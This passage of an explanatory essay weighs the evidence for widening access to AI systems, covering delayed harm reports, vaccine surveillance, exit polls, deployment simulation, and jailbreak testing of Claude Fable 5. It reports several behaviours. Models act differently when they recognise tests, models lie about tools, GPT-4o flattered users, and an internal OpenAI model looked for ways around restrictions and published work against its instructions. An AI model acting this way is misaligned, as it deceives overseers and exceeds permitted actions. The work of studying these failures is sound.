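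Reporting requirements can shorten only the last part of such a delay, because a company cannot report an incident before finding it. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and from January 2027 New York's RAISE Act will require it within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Both deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident. The Philadelphia tip was probably too minor to count under either law, but if it had counted, the first 72 of its 81 days would have passed before either deadline began. The White House also made reporting mandatory after Anthropic's disclosures, according to Curi, Caputo and Fried's *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (2026). The White House statement specified no penalties.

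### Estimating the reports still to come

An election desk can ask officials how many ballots they have left to count, but nobody can tell a developer how many harms are still unreported. It has to estimate the number from past delays, a method called *nowcasting*. *A novel method to monitor COVID-19 fatality rate in real-time* describes a version of Nishiura and colleagues' estimator that weights each day's cases by the share of deaths that should have occurred by now. A developer could do the same with sessions:

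| Month of use | Sessions | Share of harms that should have surfaced | Sessions that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 100% | 10,000 |
| 2 | 20,000 | 70% | 14,000 |
| 3 | 40,000 | 40% | 16,000 |
| 4 | 80,000 | 10% | 8,000 |
| Total | 150,000 | | 48,000 |

If the developer has received 12 reports, the simple rate is 8 per 100,000 sessions and the corrected rate is 25. The developer should expect about 26 more reports from sessions that have already taken place.

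It is easy to misjudge how long reports take to arrive. When a system is three months old, every observed delay is shorter than three months. *Estimates of the severity of coronavirus disease 2019* warns that observed delays in a growing epidemic are misleading for this reason, which tends to make early estimates of the death rate too low. A new "report a problem" button could cause the opposite error, because faster reporting looks like an increase in harm.

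### Results that arrive after a trial stops

Medical trials often stop enrolling patients before they have outcomes for everyone already treated. When investigators stopped the Brazilian stroke trial described earlier, 47 outcomes were still to come. Those results barely changed the estimate, but late results in another trial might contradict the early ones.

*Group Sequential Tests for Delayed Responses* (Hampson and Jennison, 2013) presents clinical trial designs that account from the start for "pipeline" patients, who have been treated but whose outcomes have not yet arrived. At each interim analysis, the investigators decide only whether to stop enrolling. If they stop, they wait for the remaining outcomes and then compare all the data with a final threshold. They choose the thresholds for stopping enrollment and for the final decision together, so the test's error rates account for the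 possibility that late results change the verdict. Delay reduces the benefit of stopping early because the pipeline patients have already been treated. Measuring a faster outcome that predicts the slow one can recover part of that benefit.

A developer could separate the same two decisions by closing admission when the results look good, then waiting for the outstanding reports before expanding. In the planned test described earlier, a system passed if it had at most four severe events in 10,000 sessions. A system with one event per 1,000 sessions has about a 3 percent chance of passing. If half of the sessions are too recent for their harms to have surfaced, its chance rises to 44 percent. An e-process fails in the same way if the developer counts each session as clean as soon as it ends.

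### How vaccine monitors watch for harm

Vaccines reach millions of people after trials on far fewer, so health authorities keep looking for rare side effects. The Vaccine Safety Datalink, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and several American health maintenance organisations set up in 1990, searches patients' medical records for them. A passive system relies on people to report side effects they suspect. Active surveillance like the Datalink can also find cases that no doctor or parent connected to a vaccine, which raises the detection probability.

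The Datalink introduced *rapid cycle analysis*, which repeats a test as data accumulate, in 2005, according to *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance*. Its analysts often use the maximised sequential test of Kulldorff and colleagues (2011), from *A Maximized Sequential Probability Ratio Test for Drug and Vaccine Safety Surveillance*. Wald's test needs a specific alternative, such as a doubled risk. The maximised test uses whichever increase in risk best fits the data so far. If the analysts expected μ events without any extra risk and have seen a larger number c, the likelihood ratio is

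e^(μ − c) × (c/μ)^c.

With 5 expected events and 13 observed, the likelihood ratio is about 83. Because the test uses whichever alternative best fits the data, a threshold of 20 would cause too many false alarms. If surveillance ends at 10 expected events, the ratio must reach roughly 32 to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5 percent. *Post-approval safety studies of vaccines in pregnancy* describes a version that instead distributes the allowed false-alarm probability gradually as information arrives. The paper also recommends following any signal with a larger study, because a rapid analysis can do little to adjust for differences between patients.

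The Datalink's best-known success was detecting a seizure risk from a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox. After rapid cycle analysis raised a signal for seizures, *Measles-Mumps-Rubella-Varicella Combination Vaccine and the Risk of Febrile Seizures* (Klein et al., 2010) compared 83,107 children who received the combined vaccine with 376,354 who received the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and the chickenpox vaccine as separate injections on the same day. Seizures seven to ten days after vaccination were about twice as common with the combined vaccine, or about one extra seizure for every 2,300 doses. At that rate, only two extra seizures would be expected in a trial that gave the combined vaccine to 4,600 children. Doses given within the past week could not yet be counted as safe, because most of the risk period was still to come.

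Changes in detection can mislead. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes an early trial run in which the Datalink's developers tested their method on an old whooping cough vaccine that they expected to cause more seizures than its replacement. The data suggested the reverse. Recorded seizure rates had been rising over time, most likely because the participating organisations had become better at collecting data. An AI developer that improves its monitoring between stages should likewise expect the reported harm rate to rise.

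According to *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea*, such monitoring is particularly useful when a vaccine is new or when health authorities recommend it to more people. Widening access to an AI system is similar, but the developer has less information. Vaccine monitors know roughly how many seizures to expect without the vaccine, and the same medical records show both who was vaccinated and who had a seizure. A developer often knows neither the normal rate of a harm nor what happened to its users afterwards. It could contact a random sample of users two months later, but a sample of a few thousand would reveal only fairly common harms.

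Vaccine surveillance also assumes there is no extra risk until the data show otherwise. The manufacturer has already borne the burden of proof in trials. For an AI developer, the maximised test is therefore better for deciding when to roll back than when to expand.

### What a developer can watch while it waits

Banks have long had to judge fraud detectors before they know which payments were fraudulent, because customers may take weeks to notice a false charge. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) calls this wait the "blind period". It scores the available evidence on how complete, fresh, reliable and representative it is, and tests whether other signals can reveal problems before the outcomes arrive.

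Solozobov simulated blind periods of 30 to 180 days using about 590,000 transactions and introduced artificial changes. The monitor detected every change in the mix of transactions. It missed changes to which transactions were fraudulent when the transactions looked the same as before. Those changes also degraded the evidence fastest. After 60 days the score was 0.242, compared with 0.418 when nothing had changed.

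An AI developer could similarly notice within days that its users had started asking more medical questions. But if an update made the answers subtly worse while the questions stayed the same, the developer would see no change in the requests. The developer could review the answers, but some mistakes become apparent only when a patient gets worse. Solozobov does not specify how low the score should fall before anyone acts, so developers cannot yet use the method to decide when to hold.

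### Counting only sessions that are old enough

The simplest correction is to count only exposures old enough for their harms to have surfaced. Lipsitch and colleagues describe the same approach for epidemics, and warn that it can leave a very small sample early on. For a developer, it would work like this:

1. Use past incidents, including ones that took a long time to surface, to choose a waiting period within which nearly all reportable harms should appear.
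2. Calculate the severe-event rate only from sessions older than that, and from the harms reported within the waiting period after each one.
3. Divide the rate, or its upper bound, by a cautious estimate of the detection probability.
4. Act on a harm from a newer session at once, even though it does not yet enter the rate.

Suppose the total number of sessions has doubled every month to reach 1.2 million, the waiting period is two months, and nobody has reported a severe event. Only 300,000 sessions are old enough to count. They give an upper bound of one severe event per 100,000 sessions if the developer hears about every such event, or two per 100,000 if it hears about roughly half.

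In two months, all 1.2 million sessions to date will be old enough to count as evidence. If the developer holds use at its latest monthly level, the total will be 2.4 million by then. If use keeps doubling, it will be 4.8 million. Either way, 1.2 million sessions will count, so the extra 2.4 million from continued doubling expose people to risk without adding evidence to that decision.

Waiting also makes frequent updates a bigger obstacle to testing. If a developer replaces its model every month and waits two months for reports, no session from the current version will ever be old enough to count.

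## Can tests before release stand in for evidence from use?

Evidence from use arrives slowly, and people may get hurt while the developer waits for it. Tests before release are faster and put no users at risk, but they help only if they predict what happens after release. News organizations have used a similar kind of early evidence, the exit poll, for decades, and can check it against the real vote within days.

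### How exit polls go wrong

American pollsters choose precincts at random and station interviewers outside the polling places. ABC News' *What you need to know about the Election Day Voter Poll* (2026) explains that interviewers approach voters at a fixed interval, such as every fifth or ninth voter. Those who agree to take part fill in a short questionnaire and put it in a box.

Some voters refuse to answer exit polls. Interviewers record their apparent age, race and sex, and the pollsters give more weight to similar voters who agreed. This corrects the results if, say, older voters refuse more often, but not if one candidate's supporters refuse more often than otherwise similar supporters of the other, because nobody knows how the refusers voted. After the count, the pollsters adjust their results to match the official vote, so the final version of an exit poll looks accurate however wrong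 it was on the day.

The 2004 presidential election shows how large the error can be. The exit poll had John Kerry ahead of George W. Bush by 51 to 48 percent nationally, but Bush won by 2.5 points. According to Edison Media Research and Mitofsky International's *Evaluation of Edison/Mitofsky Election System 2004* (2005), the poll overstated Kerry's margin by more than one standard error in 26 states and Bush's in four, whereas chance alone should produce about eight of each.

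The error came from the interviews within precincts, not from the choice of precincts. When the pollsters put the real votes from the same precincts into their model, the average error was only 0.4 points, in Bush's favour. But the interviews overstated Kerry's margin within precincts by an average of 6.5 points. Only 53 percent of the selected voters had completed the questionnaire. The pollsters calculated that the error could have arisen if 56 percent of Kerry voters and 50 percent of Bush voters took part. In an evenly split precinct, that difference would give Kerry a false lead of nearly 6 points.

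Some interviewers may also have chosen whom to approach. The error was 10.5 points where they were supposed to stop every tenth voter, but it was still about 4 points where they had to stop everyone.

Despite these errors, the networks' shared system projected no wrong winners in 2004. It projected lopsided races when the polls closed, with help from the exit poll, but projected close ones only after real votes came in. It required a lead of at least 2.6 standard errors, which corresponds to 99.5 percent confidence if sampling is the only source of error, though in 2004 there were clearly other sources.

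### Measuring change instead

British pollsters reduce the problem by returning to the same polling stations at each election. In *Surprise, surprise! (again)*, Curtice, Fisher and colleagues (2017) describe interviewing about 30,000 people at 144 of Britain's roughly 40,000 stations and measuring the change since the previous exit poll. Suppose a party won 40 percent of the vote in a constituency at the last election, when the exit poll gave it 43 percent at one station there. If the new poll gives it 48 percent at that station, the analysts infer a rise of 5 points and estimate 45 percent for the constituency. This cancels out any constant bias, such as one party's supporters always being more willing to answer.

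The analysts then relate these changes to the constituencies' features, predict the result in every seat, and add up each party's chances of winning to forecast how many seats it will win. In 2017 they forecast 314 seats for the Conservatives, who won 318.

A few good forecasts had made the exit poll look more reliable than it was. Firth, the statistician who proposed the method, wrote in *Why we should trust the exit poll — but not too much!* (2019) that an error of roughly 5 to 15 seats was normal, and he called the best forecasts "unwarrantably accurate". In 2024 the poll gave the Conservatives 131 seats and they won 121. The Journal, an Irish news site, treated a miss of that size as unusual, but the 10-seat error was well within Firth's range.

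The method also depends on the bias staying the same. American exit polls overstated the Democratic margin within precincts by an average of 1.8 points in 2000 and 6.5 in 2004, so subtracting the 2000 error from the 2004 polls would have removed less than a third of their error.

### Voters who never reach the polling place

Exit polls also miss people who vote early. The research organisation NORC reports that the share of Americans voting absentee or by mail rose from 5 percent in 1972 to 62 percent in 2024. AP gave up exit polls after 2016, partly because of such changes and partly because it no longer trusted the results. Fortune (2018) also describes a worry that voters who distrust news organisations might refuse to answer or lie.

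AP's replacement, VoteCast, contacted registered voters directly. But only 2.4 percent of its random sample responded in 2024, according to AP-NORC's *AP VoteCast* (2025), and the pollsters added volunteers from online panels, whose answers they had to calibrate. In 2020, VoteCast overstated Biden's margin in Arizona by about 6 points.

AP has since switched again. WGAU's *What to know about The AP Voter Poll* (2026) describes a survey that combines about 75,000 interviews before election day with about 25,000 at polling places in 15 states. Combining methods covers more voters, but the pollsters still have to predict who will vote. In the 2025 elections, SSRS, which runs the poll, got more accurate estimates at poll closing when it based its model of likely voters on the 2017 electorate rather than the 2021 one.

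### When a model recognises a test

Safety tests have similar weaknesses. Testers choose the tasks, and a model that detects a test may behave differently during it, much as a voter may hide an unpopular choice from an interviewer.

Suppose a model misbehaves in one session per 1,000 unless it recognises that it is being tested, in which case it never misbehaves. If it recognises 99 percent of tests, the testers will measure one failure per 100,000 sessions, and the rate in use will be 100 times as high. Running more of the same tests won't reveal the difference.

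Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models often know when someone is evaluating them. Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, applied their measure and two others to GPT-5.2, a model released in December 2025:

| Measure | Real use | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model, shown the record, classifies it as a test | 5.4% | 98.9–100% |
| The model writes in its reasoning that someone is testing its alignment | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
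| The model reasons about how someone is overseeing it | 0.12% | 0.84–76% |

The near-perfect detection rate shows that the tests contain obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". But the researchers put the question to a separate copy of the model, so the rate does not show that the model noticed those cues while working. The model's written reasoning is better evidence of what it noticed, though it may leave things out. In real conversations, for example, GPT-5.2 wrote that it was in an evaluation in 10.3 of every 100,000 responses, compared with 2.2 for GPT-5.4. The newer model may have been less suspicious, or may only have written down its suspicions less often.

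None of these figures measures how much the model's behaviour changes. Automated monitors judged that awareness of testing influenced decisions more often in alignment tests than in simulated conversations, but they inferred this from the model's reasoning. A more direct experiment would give a model the same tasks with and without cues that it is being tested, and compare how often it misbehaves.

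### Simulating a deployment

Williams and colleagues also tried to make tests more like real use. Their method, *deployment simulation*, replays old conversations with a new model:

1. Draw conversations at random from recent use of the current model.
2. Cut each one off after a user's message, leaving a conversation *prefix*.
3. Have the new model write the next response.
4. Search the responses for new kinds of misbehaviour, and count the known kinds.
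5. After release, count the same things in real use and compare.

The new model receives real requests in roughly their usual proportions, so the tests represent recent use and are harder to recognise. The detector classified 5.1 percent of simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones.

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. They forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for the last three models. The data did not include conversations from business customers or outside developers, or conversations with attached files.

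For GPT-5.4, they registered their forecasts publicly on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The revised forecasts were therefore blind to the results, although the researchers did not make them entirely in advance. Five of the 20 show how much the accuracy varied:

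| Incidents per 100,000 responses | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts for three models had a median error of a factor of 1.5. The worst miss for GPT-5.4 was a forecast that was too low by a factor of 21. It was for "calculator hacking", which means using the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search.

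For 12 of the 13 kinds of disallowed content whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that caused trouble in the past, were right for seven.

However, the simulation was only about as accurate overall as simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. It was closer in eight of the 11 categories where rates had changed a lot, but a developer doesn't know beforehand which categories those will be. It was also more accurate than estimates based on the usual tests in six of nine categories, though the researchers do not treat that comparison as confirmed because they corrected mistakes in the analysis after seeing the outcomes.

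Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. When the researchers removed that source of error by comparing simulations only with each other, the largest remaining error was about a factor of 2.5.

A partial remedy, modeled on the British exit poll, is to simulate the old model too and use only the change between the two simulations. With GPT-5.2, harassment occurred 56.0 times per 100,000 responses in real use, but the simulated rate was 37.6. The simulated rate for GPT-5.4 was 36.5, so this method predicts 56.0 × 36.5/37.6, or about 54. The real rate was 63.4, much closer to 54 than to the original forecast of 36.5. But the same correction would have made the forecast for sexual content worse, so the simulation's bias evidently isn't constant.

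### What old conversations cannot show

A simulation based on old conversations can find only the failures that those conversations provoke. If a new model can control a user's bank account, people will ask it to do things they never asked of its predecessor. News events and new tools can also change what people ask. Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence that the method would still work after a sudden, large advance in what models can do.

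Agents are harder to simulate because they act on files and websites that keep changing. The researchers had another model imitate the responses of the agent's tools, and tested this method on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. A judge model then had to pick the real session from a pair containing one real and one simulated session. At first, it picked the simulated one 11.6 percent of the time. That rose to 49.5 percent, about the rate expected from guessing, when the imitating model had access to the original code, past tool responses and other context.

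A more basic problem is that tests before release can miss rare failures. OpenAI says its experiments could not be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. That limit is uncomfortably close to the tolerated rate in earlier examples, one severe event per 100,000 sessions.

An outside auditor could run a rougher version of this test without seeing private conversations, at least for ordinary chat. When Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data.

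### Tests that stop the model too soon

A test can also understate what a system is able to do, because testers limit how long it may work. They usually set the limit in *tokens*, the short pieces of text that models read and write. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how much this matters for the UK AI Security Institute. (The Institute's tool for ending evaluations early concerns how many attempts to run, whereas this limit applies within each attempt.)

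Researchers gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic much larger budgets than usual on five benchmarks. The models could submit answers repeatedly and summarise their earlier work when they filled their context windows. Each model attempted every task ten times, and in half of those attempts it learned whether each answer was right.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Average gain (percentage points) |
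|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains differed widely between models, and the FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when models were told whether their answers were right and 8.3 points when they weren't told. Most users can't provide this feedback, but a hacker can, because an attack either works or fails.

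That makes the cybersecurity results more worrying. McFadyen and colleagues also analysed 71 hacking exercises with a limit of 50 million tokens, and all ten models were still improving when they reached it. In a simulated network attack with a limit of 100 million tokens, three of five models were still improving at the limit. The testers therefore measured only the minimum these models could do, and a determined attacker might use more tokens.

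Newer models generally gained more from large budgets because they could solve harder tasks. A developer that keeps the same budget from one model to the next may therefore miss a larger share of each new model's abilities. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting results across a range of budgets. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, the developer should not treat that score as the model's limit.

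### The case for trying the real thing

If models recognise tests and users do things that testers don't expect, developers can let some people use the system before everyone else. Joey KL argues on the forum LessWrong that developers should add this kind of gradual deployment as a further layer of safety assurance, because it is hard to build tests that an increasingly intelligent model can't distinguish from real use. Some developers already release systems internally or to early users, but he thinks they don't use the results systematically enough.

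Gathering evidence from real use exposes people to the risk. The bad system from earlier examples causes an average of one severe event per 10,000 sessions, so a pilot with 10,000 sessions will detect the problem mainly through someone getting hurt. Williams and colleagues describe the same dilemma for agents, since an unreleased model acting on live systems can cause the harms its developer is trying to forecast.

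The objection is decisive for some harms and weak for others. A few users can safely discover that an assistant misquotes documents, provided they know it is experimental and check its work. Nobody should learn from a pilot whether a model will help someone make a biological weapon. For harms like that, the developer has to rely on well-funded tests by skilled attackers, even though these tests predict real use imperfectly.

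A model may also be able to recognize a small pilot, for example if the developer tells it that it is serving trusted testers or if those testers keep asking it unusual questions.

### How much weight a test deserves

Election analysts don't have to choose between early and late evidence. In 2004 they averaged the exit poll with an estimate from polls taken before the election, giving each a weight. Edison Media Research and Mitofsky International compared the results with the final margins:

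| Average error in the margin (points) | Exit poll | Earlier polls | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| President | 6.1 | 3.1 | 4.5 |
| Senate | 5.4 | 7.5 | 4.7 |

In the Senate races, combining the exit polls with earlier polls was more accurate than using either alone. In the presidential race, ignoring the exit poll would have been better, but nobody could be sure of that on the day. The disagreement was still useful, because the exit polls in nine states differed so much from the earlier polls that at 4:30 p.m. the pollsters warned the networks to expect large errors there.

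A developer can combine a test with a pilot in a similar way, using the test's past errors to decide how far to trust it. Suppose a simulation forecasts one severe event per 100,000 sessions. One of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of about 20, so the developer might start with a 5 percent chance that the true rate is 20 per 100,000 and a 95 percent chance that the forecast is right. The pilot then changes those odds:

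| Result of 10,000 pilot sessions | Chance that the forecast was 20 times too low |
|---|---|
| No severe events | 0.8% |
| Two severe events | 76% |

The pilot is far too small to measure a rate of one per 100,000, but large enough to reveal a badly wrong forecast.

The starting figure of 5 percent is very uncertain, because one bad forecast in 20 is compatible with a long-run rate of anywhere from about 0.1 to 25 percent. If the rate were 25 percent, a clean pilot would still leave about a 5 percent chance that the forecast was badly wrong. The record also comes from fairly common misbehaviour in ordinary chat, so it provides little evidence of how well the method predicts rare disasters or deliberate abuse.

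A developer could rely on a test alone only if the forecast were below the tolerated rate by a margin larger than the test's past errors, just as election desks rely on exit polls alone only in lopsided races. If the tolerated rate is one per 100,000 and the test has been off by a factor of 21, the forecast would have to be below about one per 2 million, which is ten times rarer than anything OpenAI's simulation could measure.

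A developer that wants a fixed limit on the chance of wrongly declaring a system safe can use the pre-release test's forecast only to set the bet in an e-process. A bad forecast then makes the pilot longer, but the limit still holds.

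## What have AI developers relied on when widening access?

When widening access, developers have mostly relied on pre-release tests, a short period of limited use and the judgement of a few senior staff. An early example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI at first withheld in 2019 for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. OpenAI published a small version in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. In *GPT-2: 1.5B Release* (2019), it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". That was weak evidence, because people ran the model on their own computers, where OpenAI could neither see how they used it nor withdraw it.

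### An update that users liked

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's own account, reports that the new version did well on offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, and that the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction and launched the update.

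Within days, users were posting examples of ChatGPT praising terrible ideas. OpenAI changed the system prompt on the Sunday after the launch and began restoring the previous version of the model the next day. It later described the decision to launch as "the wrong call".

A larger trial would probably not have helped. OpenAI was measuring whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery, so more data would have made it more confident in the wrong conclusion. The expert testers had noticed the problem but had no measurements to weigh against the favourable metrics. OpenAI said it would in future block launches over concerns about a model's behaviour even when the metrics looked good. It also planned to test for sycophancy and let volunteers try some updates first.

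### Failures that appeared in internal use

The long-running model that OpenAI paused in 2026 could work on one problem for hours or days. OpenAI gave a limited number of staff access to it and monitored what it did. Earlier models had given up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. Some of its actions looked acceptable individually but together produced a result its users would not have approved. In one case it published work outside the company, against its instructions. OpenAI quickly withdrew the work, but outsiders had already built on it.

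OpenAI's existing tests had missed these failures. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions during long sessions. It also added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. To check the new safeguards, it replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access and several weeks later reported no serious circumvention.

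The small first stage worked, since the failures happened where staff could see and stop them. The evidence for restoring access was weaker. OpenAI didn't say how many situations it replayed or how many sessions took place in those several weeks. It had also designed the safeguards in response to the same failures it replayed, so a good result was weaker evidence than one on new cases would have been. However, OpenAI was deciding only whether to resume limited internal use, which requires less evidence than a public release.

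### Claude Fable 5 and a thousand hours of testing

In April 2026, Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview only to a group of organisations that defend important software, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. On 9 June it released a successor to trusted partners as Mythos 5 and released the same model to the public, with stronger safeguards, as Fable 5 (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable 5's safeguards included classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect potentially dangerous requests and usually pass them to a weaker model.

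The case for releasing Fable 5 therefore depended on how well the safeguards could resist *jailbreaks*, which are techniques for bypassing them. The worst kind is a universal jailbreak, which lets someone use the model almost as if it had no safeguards. Anthropic had several kinds of evidence:

- Outside participants in a bug bounty, which pays people for finding faults, spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak.
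- An outside partner tried single harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none.
- On a benchmark of 41 browser vulnerabilities, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts to write an exploit, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).
- The UK AI Security Institute found a jailbreak for single questions within a few hours. After about two more days, it could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, though not a complete long task.

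The Institute was still testing when Anthropic released Fable 5. Participants in the public part of the bug bounty attacked an older model with similar safeguards rather than Fable 5.

Under Anthropic's scaling policy, its specialists write up their findings and colleagues comment on them. An executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer then decides how the new model changes the company's assessment of risk. Anthropic expected its safeguard classifiers to hold up for "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", which is unusually close to a testable standard. The Institute's attack had not defeated them after about two days, but it was still making progress.

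If each hour of effort has the same chance of producing a universal jailbreak, 1,000 hours without one are still consistent with a rate of up to about three per 1,000 hours, by the rule of three. Attackers of similar skill who spent 10,000 hours might then find as many as 30, and they would need to publish only one. Real attackers also build on what they have learned, as the Institute's testers did, so their chance of success may rise with time. Anthropic planned to detect successful attacks through monitoring and required all customers to let it keep their data for 30 days. That would help with harms that surface quickly, but the records would usually be gone before a harm that took as long to surface as the false tip in Philadelphia came to light.

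### The government order

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

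Anthropic considered the finding minor. It reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic described the Amazon technique as narrow and the work it unlocked as routine for people who defend computer systems. It argued that recalling models over findings like this would stop nearly all new releases across the industry.

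The comparison with other models is a strong argument about this finding, because an attacker who could get the same help elsewhere gained little from Fable 5. It is a weaker argument about the safeguards. Anthropic had designed them to block some harmless requests as a safety margin, and the Amazon researchers got through part of that margin. The comparison does not show whether the same approach could have led to something worse.

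In a letter on 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers but did not mention any change for Fable 5, as Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extremely strong. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

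The two sides had not agreed beforehand on what kind of jailbreak would justify a recall. Anthropic has since proposed a severity scale from 0 to 4. It scores how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily attackers can find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets a 0 whatever its other scores. If Anthropic is right about the Amazon finding, that finding would presumably get a 0.

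A scale like this would make future disputes easier to settle, although Anthropic drafted it after a dispute in which it had a stake. Its baseline also moves as other tools improve. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw would have been severe then, because no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw. A moving baseline makes sense for judging what one model adds, but if all developers release more capable models together, each can score 0 while attackers as a group become much more capable.

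### Why blocking a known technique shows so little

The 99 percent figure is how often the new classifier stops this technique. A developer deciding whether to restore access also needs to know how often it stops techniques that nobody has reported yet. The two rates can be very different, just as patching 10 failed test prompts does little to reduce the failure rate on new ones.

A developer can estimate how much it has yet to find from the pattern of what it has found. Suppose researchers report 20 successful jailbreaks. Five use the same technique, and each of the other 15 uses a technique that appears only once. I. J. Good published a simple estimate for this situation in 1953, based on an idea of Alan Turing's:

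chance that the next one is new ≈ number seen exactly once / total number seen.

Here that is 15/20, or 75 percent. Even if the developer perfectly blocked all 16 known techniques, it would prevent only about a quarter of the successful jailbreaks it should expect from similar attackers. If all 20 reports had used the same few techniques several times each, the estimate would be close to zero, and blocking those techniques would be much more reassuring. From a single report, like Amazon's, the developer can tell almost nothing about which situation it is in.

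Repeated attempts also raise an attacker's chance of success. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of getting past the classifier, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says that in the few cases where the technique still works, the model's answers may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. If so, repeating this technique gains the attacker little, but that depends on the content of the answers, not on the 99 percent figure.

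The new classifier might also stop techniques that resemble the reported one. A developer could test this by leaving some known techniques out of the classifier's training and measuring how often it blocks them. A high block rate on those would be better evidence about unknown techniques than any score on the one that caused the recall, though attackers may still think of something quite different.

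### GPT-5.6 and approval by customer

While Anthropic was trying to restore its models, two White House offices asked OpenAI to initially limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The Next Web's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government would approve access customer by customer. The first group had 20 partners, according to Quartz (2026).

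The Center for AI Standards and Innovation then tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, about two weeks after the request. Altman said the company had made "many changes" after discussions with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

It is unclear who decided to widen access. A source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI permission, but a White House official said that no such permission was "required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). If the official is right, OpenAI was responsible for the decision, although it had said that a staggered release was not its preferred approach. OpenAI also pointed out that nobody had yet finalised the standards for such releases.

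Two weeks of use by twenty approved partners can reveal common faults but little about misuse, because the government chose partners it trusted. The case for the public release must therefore have depended mainly on the official tests and OpenAI's own.

### When OpenAI could not rule out the highest risk level

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks, has a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for a model called Astra, which it had not finished testing (OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026)).

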